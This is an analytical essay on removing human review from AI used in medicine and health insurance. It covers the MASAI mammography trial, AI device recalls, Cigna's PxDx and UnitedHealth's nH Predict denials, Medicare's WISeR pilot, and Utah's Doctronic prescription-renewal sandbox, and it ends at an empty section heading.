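European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The second reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. But it takes a lot of time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

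The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

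In an early safety analysis of about 80,000 women, 92% of the mammograms in the AI group had scores from 1 to 9 and so needed only one reader. The researchers had planned to consider stopping the trial if screening detected no more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but it detected 6.1.

The figures below cover the whole trial. They come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, which gives the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

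| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings and did no worse on any of these outcomes. The most important result is the rate of interval cancers, because these tend to be more dangerous and include cancers that a second reader might have caught. It was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed.

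The trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that it did. The same article quotes the researchers as saying the trial was too small to show superiority.

The rise in the share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the groups were randomly assigned and almost the same size, they should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not otherwise have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

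Some evidence points to early detection of cancers that matter. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and about half of those were high-grade, which makes them more likely to become dangerous. Results from later screening rounds would help settle the question, because early detection should leave fewer cancers to find later.

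### Why MASAI worked although readers follow bad advice

MASAI does not contradict the earlier mammography experiments, which found that radiologists miss more cancers when software overlooks them. Some radiologists in the trial may well have missed cancers because the software gave a low score, but the software helped them find enough others to outweigh any such losses. Experiments that plant errors measure the harm from bad advice, whereas MASAI measured the overall effect in ordinary screening, where most of the advice is good.

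Lång and colleagues also designed the procedure to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm, and a high score to make them less likely to overlook a cancer. They told radiologists to call back the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the software was obviously wrong. The researchers warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software once they know that trials have found it safe.

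A radiologist still read every mammogram and made the final decision, but for most women there was very little to find. In the safety analysis, radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 mammograms with scores from 1 to 7. At the 50 mammograms an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, which suggests that they are likely to perform less well on these mammograms.

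Hospitals will therefore be tempted to drop the remaining reader for low-risk mammograms. A 2023 study from Stockholm offers some support for doing so. AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. But MASAI did not test reading without a radiologist, and the radiologist does more than look at the image. In the safety analysis, radiologists called back 440 women with scores from 1 to 9, 114 of them because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. Lång and colleagues add that keeping a radiologist meets existing legal requirements, while the law on AI reading alone is unsettled.

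MASAI took place at a single centre with one type of mammography machine. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone, and most had more than five. The trial tested version 1.7 of the AI software. A later study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share hardly changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update appears to help mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

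MASAI was a research project that an ethics authority approved and public and charitable funders paid for, whereas the changes to the G5 and IDx-DR were FDA decisions. Its results give screening programmes good grounds to drop the second reader for most women, though they are not obliged to. The main pressure to do so is a shortage of radiologists, and the change would save a lot of their time. Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time directly, but they estimate that the readings avoided in the first 80,000 women would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months. A programme would also have to pay for the software.

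### What recalls of AI devices can show

If dropping human checks were making medical AI more dangerous, the harm might show up in recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI-enabled devices against the agency's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared the same way. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

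Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch products faster. The difference may also reflect sales, because faults are more likely to be found in products with more users, and the analysis did not adjust for the number of units sold.

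A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between missing evidence and recalls. Companies recalled 43 of the 903 devices it covered, including 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences, devices missing clinical performance information had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of recall, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52. The evidence that better testing prevents recalls is therefore suggestive at best.

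Ren and colleagues also found that the most common type of problem reported for the 43 recalled products was how people used the device, which affected 12 of them. These problems might include users trusting an output they should have questioned, but the category covers any use the manufacturer did not expect.

Neither study recorded whether a person was supposed to check each device's output, or whether a regulator had dropped such a check. Comparing recall rates before and after a check was removed would not reliably show the effect of removing it, because recalls can depend on reviewers noticing and reporting faults. If reviewers are inattentive, a fault may go undiscovered for years, so a device with few recalls is not necessarily accurate. The figures also exclude software exempt under the Cures Act, because it is not legally a device.

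If Abbott's customers had still been confirming every reading, the company might well have recalled the same sensors, perhaps sooner. The database would show the same recall either way. The number of people hurt before the recall would probably differ, but neither study counted them.

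## Health insurers and the doctor who must review a denial

Regulators openly dropped the requirements for a finger-prick and an eye specialist after examining evidence. In American health insurance, a doctor or another qualified professional must still review certain refusals to pay, but the reviewer can end up just signing them even though the rule hasn't changed. The insurer has a reason to let this happen, because it pays the reviewer and saves money whenever the reviewer agrees with a refusal.

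An insurer can refuse a claim for administrative reasons, such as a wrong billing code, or for medical reasons, when it considers the treatment unnecessary. Many states require a company doctor, usually called a medical director, to review medical refusals. According to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, regulators expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use their own expertise. Reviews happen either before treatment, in a process called prior authorisation, or afterwards, when the bill arrives.

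These rules apply only to denials. An insurer can let software approve claims without a doctor and select claims to deny, as long as a doctor reviews the ones selected for denial. Automating this initial sorting is often sensible, since many claims are routine and patients get a faster answer.

Former executives told ProPublica that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim before a medical director looked at it. Small claims were cheaper to pay than to deny. Requiring a doctor's review therefore protected patients both because the doctor might stop a bad denial and because the cost of the review made many small denials not worth issuing.

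### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, avoided most of the cost of having doctors review denials. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", uses a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. If a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial and sends it to a medical director. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

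Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 decisions over two months, or 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. If the doctors had spent 4.8 minutes on each claim, the average time that the federal slide limit allows for reading a Pap smear by hand, they would have needed 24,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the review system's development, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

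Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system when officials estimated, in a 2014 company presentation, that adding it to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had needed a proper review costing $200, Cigna would have lost money on them, so the savings depended on handling denials in batches. Officials acknowledged in the presentation that denials would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test to the list.

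Commercial pressure is unusually well documented in this case. Muney said that PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars", apparently referring to the whole private insurance industry. Another former official said that some executives thought the system might fall into a legal grey zone, but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was incorrect. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. But patients can still be billed for a test they have had, and people who expect such bills may avoid tests in future.

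Muney's better defence was that the list identified only claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for useless tests. Applying a fixed rule about which tests go with which illnesses may not require a doctor. Medicare automatically stops payment of wrongly coded claims, but it does not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna told patients that their tests were "not medically necessary", a judgement that can depend on facts found only in the patient's file.

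Cigna, for example, refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would normally have required a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor finally read his record and found that the test was justified. Van Terheyden is a doctor and was unusually persistent. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

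The doctors reviewed denials in name only because they had neither the time nor the information to disagree. This went on for more than a decade, even though the law already required more. California, for example, required insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim, and its former insurance commissioner doubted that a few seconds was enough. Two Cigna members later sued in California on the same ground, The Hospitalist reported.

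### nH Predict and the length of a nursing home stay

UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict is a harder case, because the company says its doctors make every denial after an individual review. UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides Medicare benefits under a government contract. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital, including rehabilitation in nursing homes.

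nH Predict compares a patient with earlier patients. It assesses the patient's mobility and mental capacity and forecasts their needs, the length of their stay and a discharge date. Such a forecast is useful for planning, since families need to know when to prepare a home. But an average is a poor guide to when one particular person can manage the stairs.

In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth pressed its staff to keep patients' stays close to the forecasts. The company gave case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the forecast length, and later tightened it to 1% (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024). On a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours. STAT's summary for the Online Journalism Awards calls this an overall target, so staff could presumably have let one patient stay longer if others left early. But they could not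 have done this for many patients, and according to the summary, staff who strayed from the forecasts risked losing their jobs. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different process, in which care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether Medicare covers a stay, a doctor reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these doctors, who receive eight to twelve weeks of training. The company has said throughout that nH Predict is a guide and does not determine coverage.

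Both accounts could be partly true. A rule that only doctors may deny care does not protect a coordinator who wants to approve care. If coordinators must answer for every stay that runs past the forecast, they have a reason to refer doubtful cases to a doctor instead of approving them. A doctor still makes each denial, as the rule requires, but the software has influenced which cases the doctor sees. Whether the doctor corrects for this depends on how many cases arrive each day and what happens to doctors who often disagree.

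### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, citing STAT's investigation. The company said the suit had no merit, Healthcare Dive reported. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the case depends on whether they did.

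In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose much of the evidence that could answer this question. The company must produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, on the savings it expected when it bought naviHealth, and on how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, but it does not have to disclose the source code. The documents could provide the kind of evidence about nH Predict that the 2014 presentation provided about PxDx.

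The order also cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is suspicious, but naviHealth brought new staff and procedures along with its software, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from the software. It also doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

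The case is still far from a verdict. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because of how UnitedHealth used the tool, and opposes the company's late attempt to add a defence based on officially filed prices. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), from September, denies any liability. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the magistrate judge, Elkins (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The parties need not be ready for trial until December 2027.

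### Why successful appeals are a poor measure of error

Because patients won more than 90% of their appeals, the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90%. But very few patients appeal, so their success rate does not establish the error rate across all denials. Rogin of PBS News reported federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million insurance denials in 2021.

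Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 20 of them (0.2%), and 18 of those appeals (90%) succeed. The other 9,980 denials may all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials. An appeal can also succeed because the patient's doctor supplies a document that was missing from the original request, so the reviewer may have made a reasonable decision on the evidence available.

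Low appeal rates should not reassure patients, because some of the worst errors may never be appealed. Someone recovering from a stroke in a nursing home may be unable to challenge an insurer, and the family may take the patient home because they cannot pay for another week.

Comparisons between insurers have the same problem. Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* (2026) reports an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of prior authorisation requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed, according to KFF. Centene reversed 93% and Kaiser Permanente 40%. Centene may have denied more requests carelessly, or it may have been more willing to admit a mistake. Finding out would require independent doctors to review a random sample of each insurer's denials, including the ones nobody appealed.

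### What the newer rules require

Medicare tightened its rules for private plans in April 2023, before the lawsuit. Plans must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or other health professional with relevant expertise must review a denial. Medicare said in February 2024 guidance that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

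California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar requirements to state-regulated insurers. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may make that decision. Any AI tool an insurer uses in these reviews must account for the patient's own circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. A Texas law passed in 2025 bars automated systems from making adverse decisions even in part, and an Arizona law passed the same year requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement.

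None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review. They differ more in what outsiders can find out:

| Rules | Minimum time | Audit | Published overturn rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | None | Medicare can audit plans | Yes, as totals for prior authorisation |
| California SB 1120 | None | State can inspect the AI tools | Not required by this law |
| Texas law of 2025 | None | State can audit use of the tools | Not required by this law |
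| WISeR, the Medicare pilot described below | None | Medicare can audit contractors every year | Contractors must disclose some data |

Insurers first published the overturn rates for Medicare Advantage in March 2026, under a separate 2024 federal rule. Becker's Payer Issues notes that the totals do not show which services insurers refused, and that insurers do not have to report the number of requests behind each percentage. The figures also exclude denials issued after treatment, so they would not cover a system like PxDx.

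Arizona's wording comes closest to prohibiting what Cigna's doctors reportedly did. But a requirement of independent judgement is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company knows how long the judgement took. European law's test of meaningful human involvement has a similar problem. Regulators could ask insurers how many denials each doctor signs per day. Companies can easily count these, and Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. A daily limit like the one for smear slides would go further, but some denials are obvious, and a uniform limit would waste doctors' time on them.

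### Paying reviewers a share of the savings

In January 2026 Medicare began using private reviewers to decide requests for advance approval in its traditional programme, in which the government pays for care directly and doctors had rarely needed such approval. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) is a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a limited set of services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. In each state, one technology company handles the requests.

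Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), software may approve a request alone, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. They can also skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

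Each company receives a percentage of the spending it prevents. To estimate that amount, Medicare counts the requests that never led to a paid claim, multiplies them by the average past cost of the service, and deducts the share of claims that its ordinary contractors would have refused anyway. If a patient or doctor wins an appeal, the company must return its payment for that case. Poor scores for accuracy and speed also reduce its pay, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records that EFF, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit.

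A simple example suggests that the penalty is too small to deter wrong refusals. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands and correctly refuses 200 requests, for $20,000. If it also refuses 50 requests that it should have approved, and all the refusals stand, it earns $25,000. The full 10% penalty reduces that to $22,500, so the company still gains $2,500 from the wrong refusals. It loses money on them only if doctors and patients get at least 28 of the 50 reversed. Medicare can also withhold payments or expel a company, which may be a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

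The pilot has a reasonable purpose. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them an incentive to do more, and an unnecessary spinal procedure can injure a patient as well as waste money. Medicare cites an earlier prior authorisation programme for routine ambulance trips that cut spending without measurable harm to patients. But it could have sought the same savings while paying the review companies for their work, as it does with its regular claims contractors. Under WISeR, a company earns nothing from a request that its clinician approves.

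### Early results from WISeR

The launch went badly. According to EFF, one request waited 83 days for an answer that companies were supposed to give within three. A month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told Medicare that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. The rules allowed this because only refusals need a clinician's review. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which Medicare challenged four of the six companies within three months. Medicare told Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington State, that its "denial patterns" raised questions. EFF's records show that Virtix refused more requests than it approved during that period.

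Texas offers some evidence that the human check can work. The Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas received initial approval, rising to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that did not pass at first (about 22 of every 38), so they were clearly doing more than signing off on the initial results. The first step also appears to have delayed treatment for many patients who qualified for it.

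The wait for approval is itself a burden. In the *Snapshot Report*, a survey of 16 Washington hospitals released by Senator Maria Cantwell's office, hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and hospitals earn money from these procedures, but Medicare has confirmed long backlogs in its own letters.

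Congress has not stopped WISeR, Medicare's prior authorization pilot. The Senate voted along party lines in July to keep it running (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had approved a ban on funding it a month earlier, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme going expires on 11 December 2026.

The best study so far compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Some of the drop probably occurred because doctors stopped requesting authorization,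 so no clinician reviewed those cases.

The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Medicare's audits, which compare the companies' decisions with its coverage rules, should help answer that question for the requests that companies refused. Members of Congress asked in a letter when Medicare would share the first audit's findings, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

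## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

Medicare lets the contractors in its WISeR pilot use software to approve payment for a treatment without a clinician. Utah is testing whether software can approve the treatment itself, starting with prescription renewals. Doctronic, a New York startup, uses AI there to decide whether patients should get more of a drug that a clinician previously prescribed. Doctors check every decision at first, and the plan is to withdraw them in stages.

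If Utah carries out the plan, this will be an authorised removal of a human check. But Dexcom and the maker of IDx-DR gave the FDA their data before the agency changed what it allowed their products to do, whereas Utah agreed to suspend its rule partly to collect data.

### How Utah suspends a rule by contract

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it run a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can test a product that state rules would otherwise block. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office and the agency that regulates the field sign a contract with one company. The contract lists the rules the agency will not enforce and sets the conditions and a term of up to 12 months. The rules still apply to everyone else, and the office can end the contract at any time.

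Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed their contract in October 2025, though it is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The service went live in December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

Under the contract, Utah's licensing division will not treat Doctronic's AI as practising without a licence when it authorises a renewal. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190, which includes blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

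A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the treatment is working. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

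### The three phases

| Phase | Which renewals | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients, later changed to the first 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the prescription has gone out |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

A doctor is in the loop only in phase one. In phase two a doctor may spot a bad renewal after the patient has started taking the pills, and in phase three most renewals never reach a doctor.

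The signed contract requires doctors to review every decision in phase two, and the office's list of later amendments does not include a switch to sampling. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in the summer of 2026 that the company would check a 10% sample in that phase, but the figure probably belongs to phase three.

The main amendment changes when phase one ends. The contract as signed would have let Doctronic leave phase one after 250 patients, even if nearly all of them took statins or blood pressure pills and doctors had seen only a handful of renewals for riskier drugs. Now each group of drugs advances separately, so with nine groups, for example, doctors would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list left phase one. *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), by the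 law firm Hooper Lundy, had already described the rule this way in January, so the amendment may only have brought the contract into line with what the parties intended.

The signed contract lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores. It leaves the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to decide whether the results are good enough. The state was stricter with its second renewal pilot, run by Legion Health for psychiatric drugs. For that pilot, the office requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000.

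### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, who judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out roughly as follows:

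| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and the second doctor agreed with the AI | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated and the doctor thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated and the doctor thought this overly cautious | 87 |

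The AI seems to separate easy cases from harder ones. If it had recommended every request, doctors would have agreed with only about 74% of its recommendations (655 plus 87 out of 1,000).

The 97% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. If the first doctors' objections had been only differences of opinion, the second doctors should have approved about 91% of the questioned cases, for a total above 99%. They approved about two-thirds, which suggests that some of these cases had a real problem.

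Utah officials wrote in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the state medical board, that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Testing this claim properly would require two doctors to judge the same cases independently, including cases the first doctor approved.

Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the 98% standard that the state set for Legion, though the two pilots may count agreement differently.

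### What the agreement rate can't show

Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and their employer needs good results to reach phase two, though the doctors may well be conscientious. They also reviewed the AI's decisions without first making their own, so some of the agreement may reflect automation bias. Doctronic could measure this bias with little extra work by hiding the AI's recommendation in a random share of cases or by planting some wrong ones.

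The doctors also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI did not ask the right question, the doctor reviewing the case might have no way to know and so agree with the AI's mistaken decision.

Agreement over a few hundred cases is also weak evidence that rare harms won't occur. If one renewal in 1,000 seriously injured a patient, there would be a 78% chance that 250 renewals included no such case, and a 29% chance that 1,250 included none. If Doctronic then handled 100,000 renewals a year, about 100 patients a year would be seriously injured. Some of this harm, such as slow kidney damage, would appear long after the doctor's review.

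Carney and Tipton, who lead the American College of Physicians and its Utah chapter, made a similar objection in a letter to the medical board. They argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence supports them.

The other safety evidence is mildly reassuring. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. A doctor was still approving every prescription at that point, so the lack of incidents is little evidence of how the AI would do alone. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards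 made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

### Tuning the system to approve more

Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overly cautious escalations. This could help patients, since unnecessary escalations delay renewals and take up doctors' time. But a looser system would probably also approve some requests that did need a doctor. If it approved all 87 of the overly cautious cases in the table and one in twenty of the 193 appropriate ones, about ten more patients per 1,000 would get renewals that doctors had thought needed closer review.

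The tuned system would also differ from the one the doctors had reviewed. Doctronic's proposal provides for regular updates to the software's safety settings, but the contract does not require the count of 250 to restart after an update. Ideally, any change that makes the AI approve more renewals would send the affected drugs back to phase one.

In its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and wrote that it was not rushing to reduce that caution.

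### Missing records and riskier drugs

The national prescription network shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not laboratory results, blood pressure readings or new diagnoses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's medical record or arrange a free video visit, according to its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026). It recommended that the company only encourage these steps and record why patients decline, because a strict requirement could shut out people without a regular doctor. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular doctor.

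Officials pointed out that ordinary renewals are often no more careful than the AI's. Covering doctors work through queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs based on the pharmacy's own records. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor. But officials also conceded that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and that the AI has no equivalent of a physical examination or a pharmacist who knows the customer.

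They defended the looser option partly by arguing that the drug list excluded medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum they proposed requiring current laboratory results before renewals of some blood thinners, and a blood test for people taking the diuretic chlorthalidone, so some drugs on the list evidently did need monitoring. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (which treats irregular heart rhythms) and butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills).

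### The medical board's demand

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the programme immediately. The letter is dated 20 April, although some accounts place the call in March, when the head of the AI office discussed the pilot at a board meeting. The signatories complained that they had learned of the contract only after the service went live, and argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. They also wrote that financial motives had been allowed to override patient safety.

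The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the state had no financial interest in the company, and that the board's role was advisory. They mainly argued that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did not address the board's concern about what would happen once that review ended.

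The board claims that every refill gets a proper reassessment. That is good practice, but many refills don't get one. The board's complaint about consultation was reasonable, though, and the state later accepted part of it. The AI office and the board now have a joint working group that discusses new proposals, and the office has started an independent review of Doctronic's data.

The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's contract cannot waive federal law, so the pilot depends on the agency not intervening. The FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI may eventually lead to clearer rules for such products.

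### The access argument and the cost of the doctor

Doctronic argues that requiring a doctor's involvement also harms patients. In *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*, the company wrote that if AI can renew a statin only with a physician reviewing every case, "we've decided the physician shortage is permanent and acceptable". It cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed.

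AI renewals can address only some of the reasons patients don't take their medication. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, a figure that includes people who cannot afford the drug. Others forget their pills or stop because of side effects. When Utah reported on the trial's first three months, it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

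Patients also get much of the convenience in phase one, while a doctor still checks renewals. They can request a renewal from home at any hour, and the AI collects the history. A doctor who spends three minutes on each case can approve 20 an hour. The case for phase three therefore depends on what patients gain from removing the doctor's check, which is probably a shorter wait and a lower price.

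Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026). If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a three-minute review costs $7.50, nearly twice the fee. Reviewing only one renewal in ten would cut the average review cost to 75 cents per renewal. The company could instead charge about $12 and have a doctor review every renewal, which would still be far less than the $39 it charges for a video visit.

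There is some evidence of commercial pressure. Doctronic approached the state, and the three phases come from its proposal, which the state attached to the contract. The company has raised $65 million from investors and has publicly argued against having a doctor review every case. A company with a financial interest therefore designed the plan to withdraw the doctor, though Utah's officials may have agreed to it because they thought it would help patients.

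### Whose name is on the prescription

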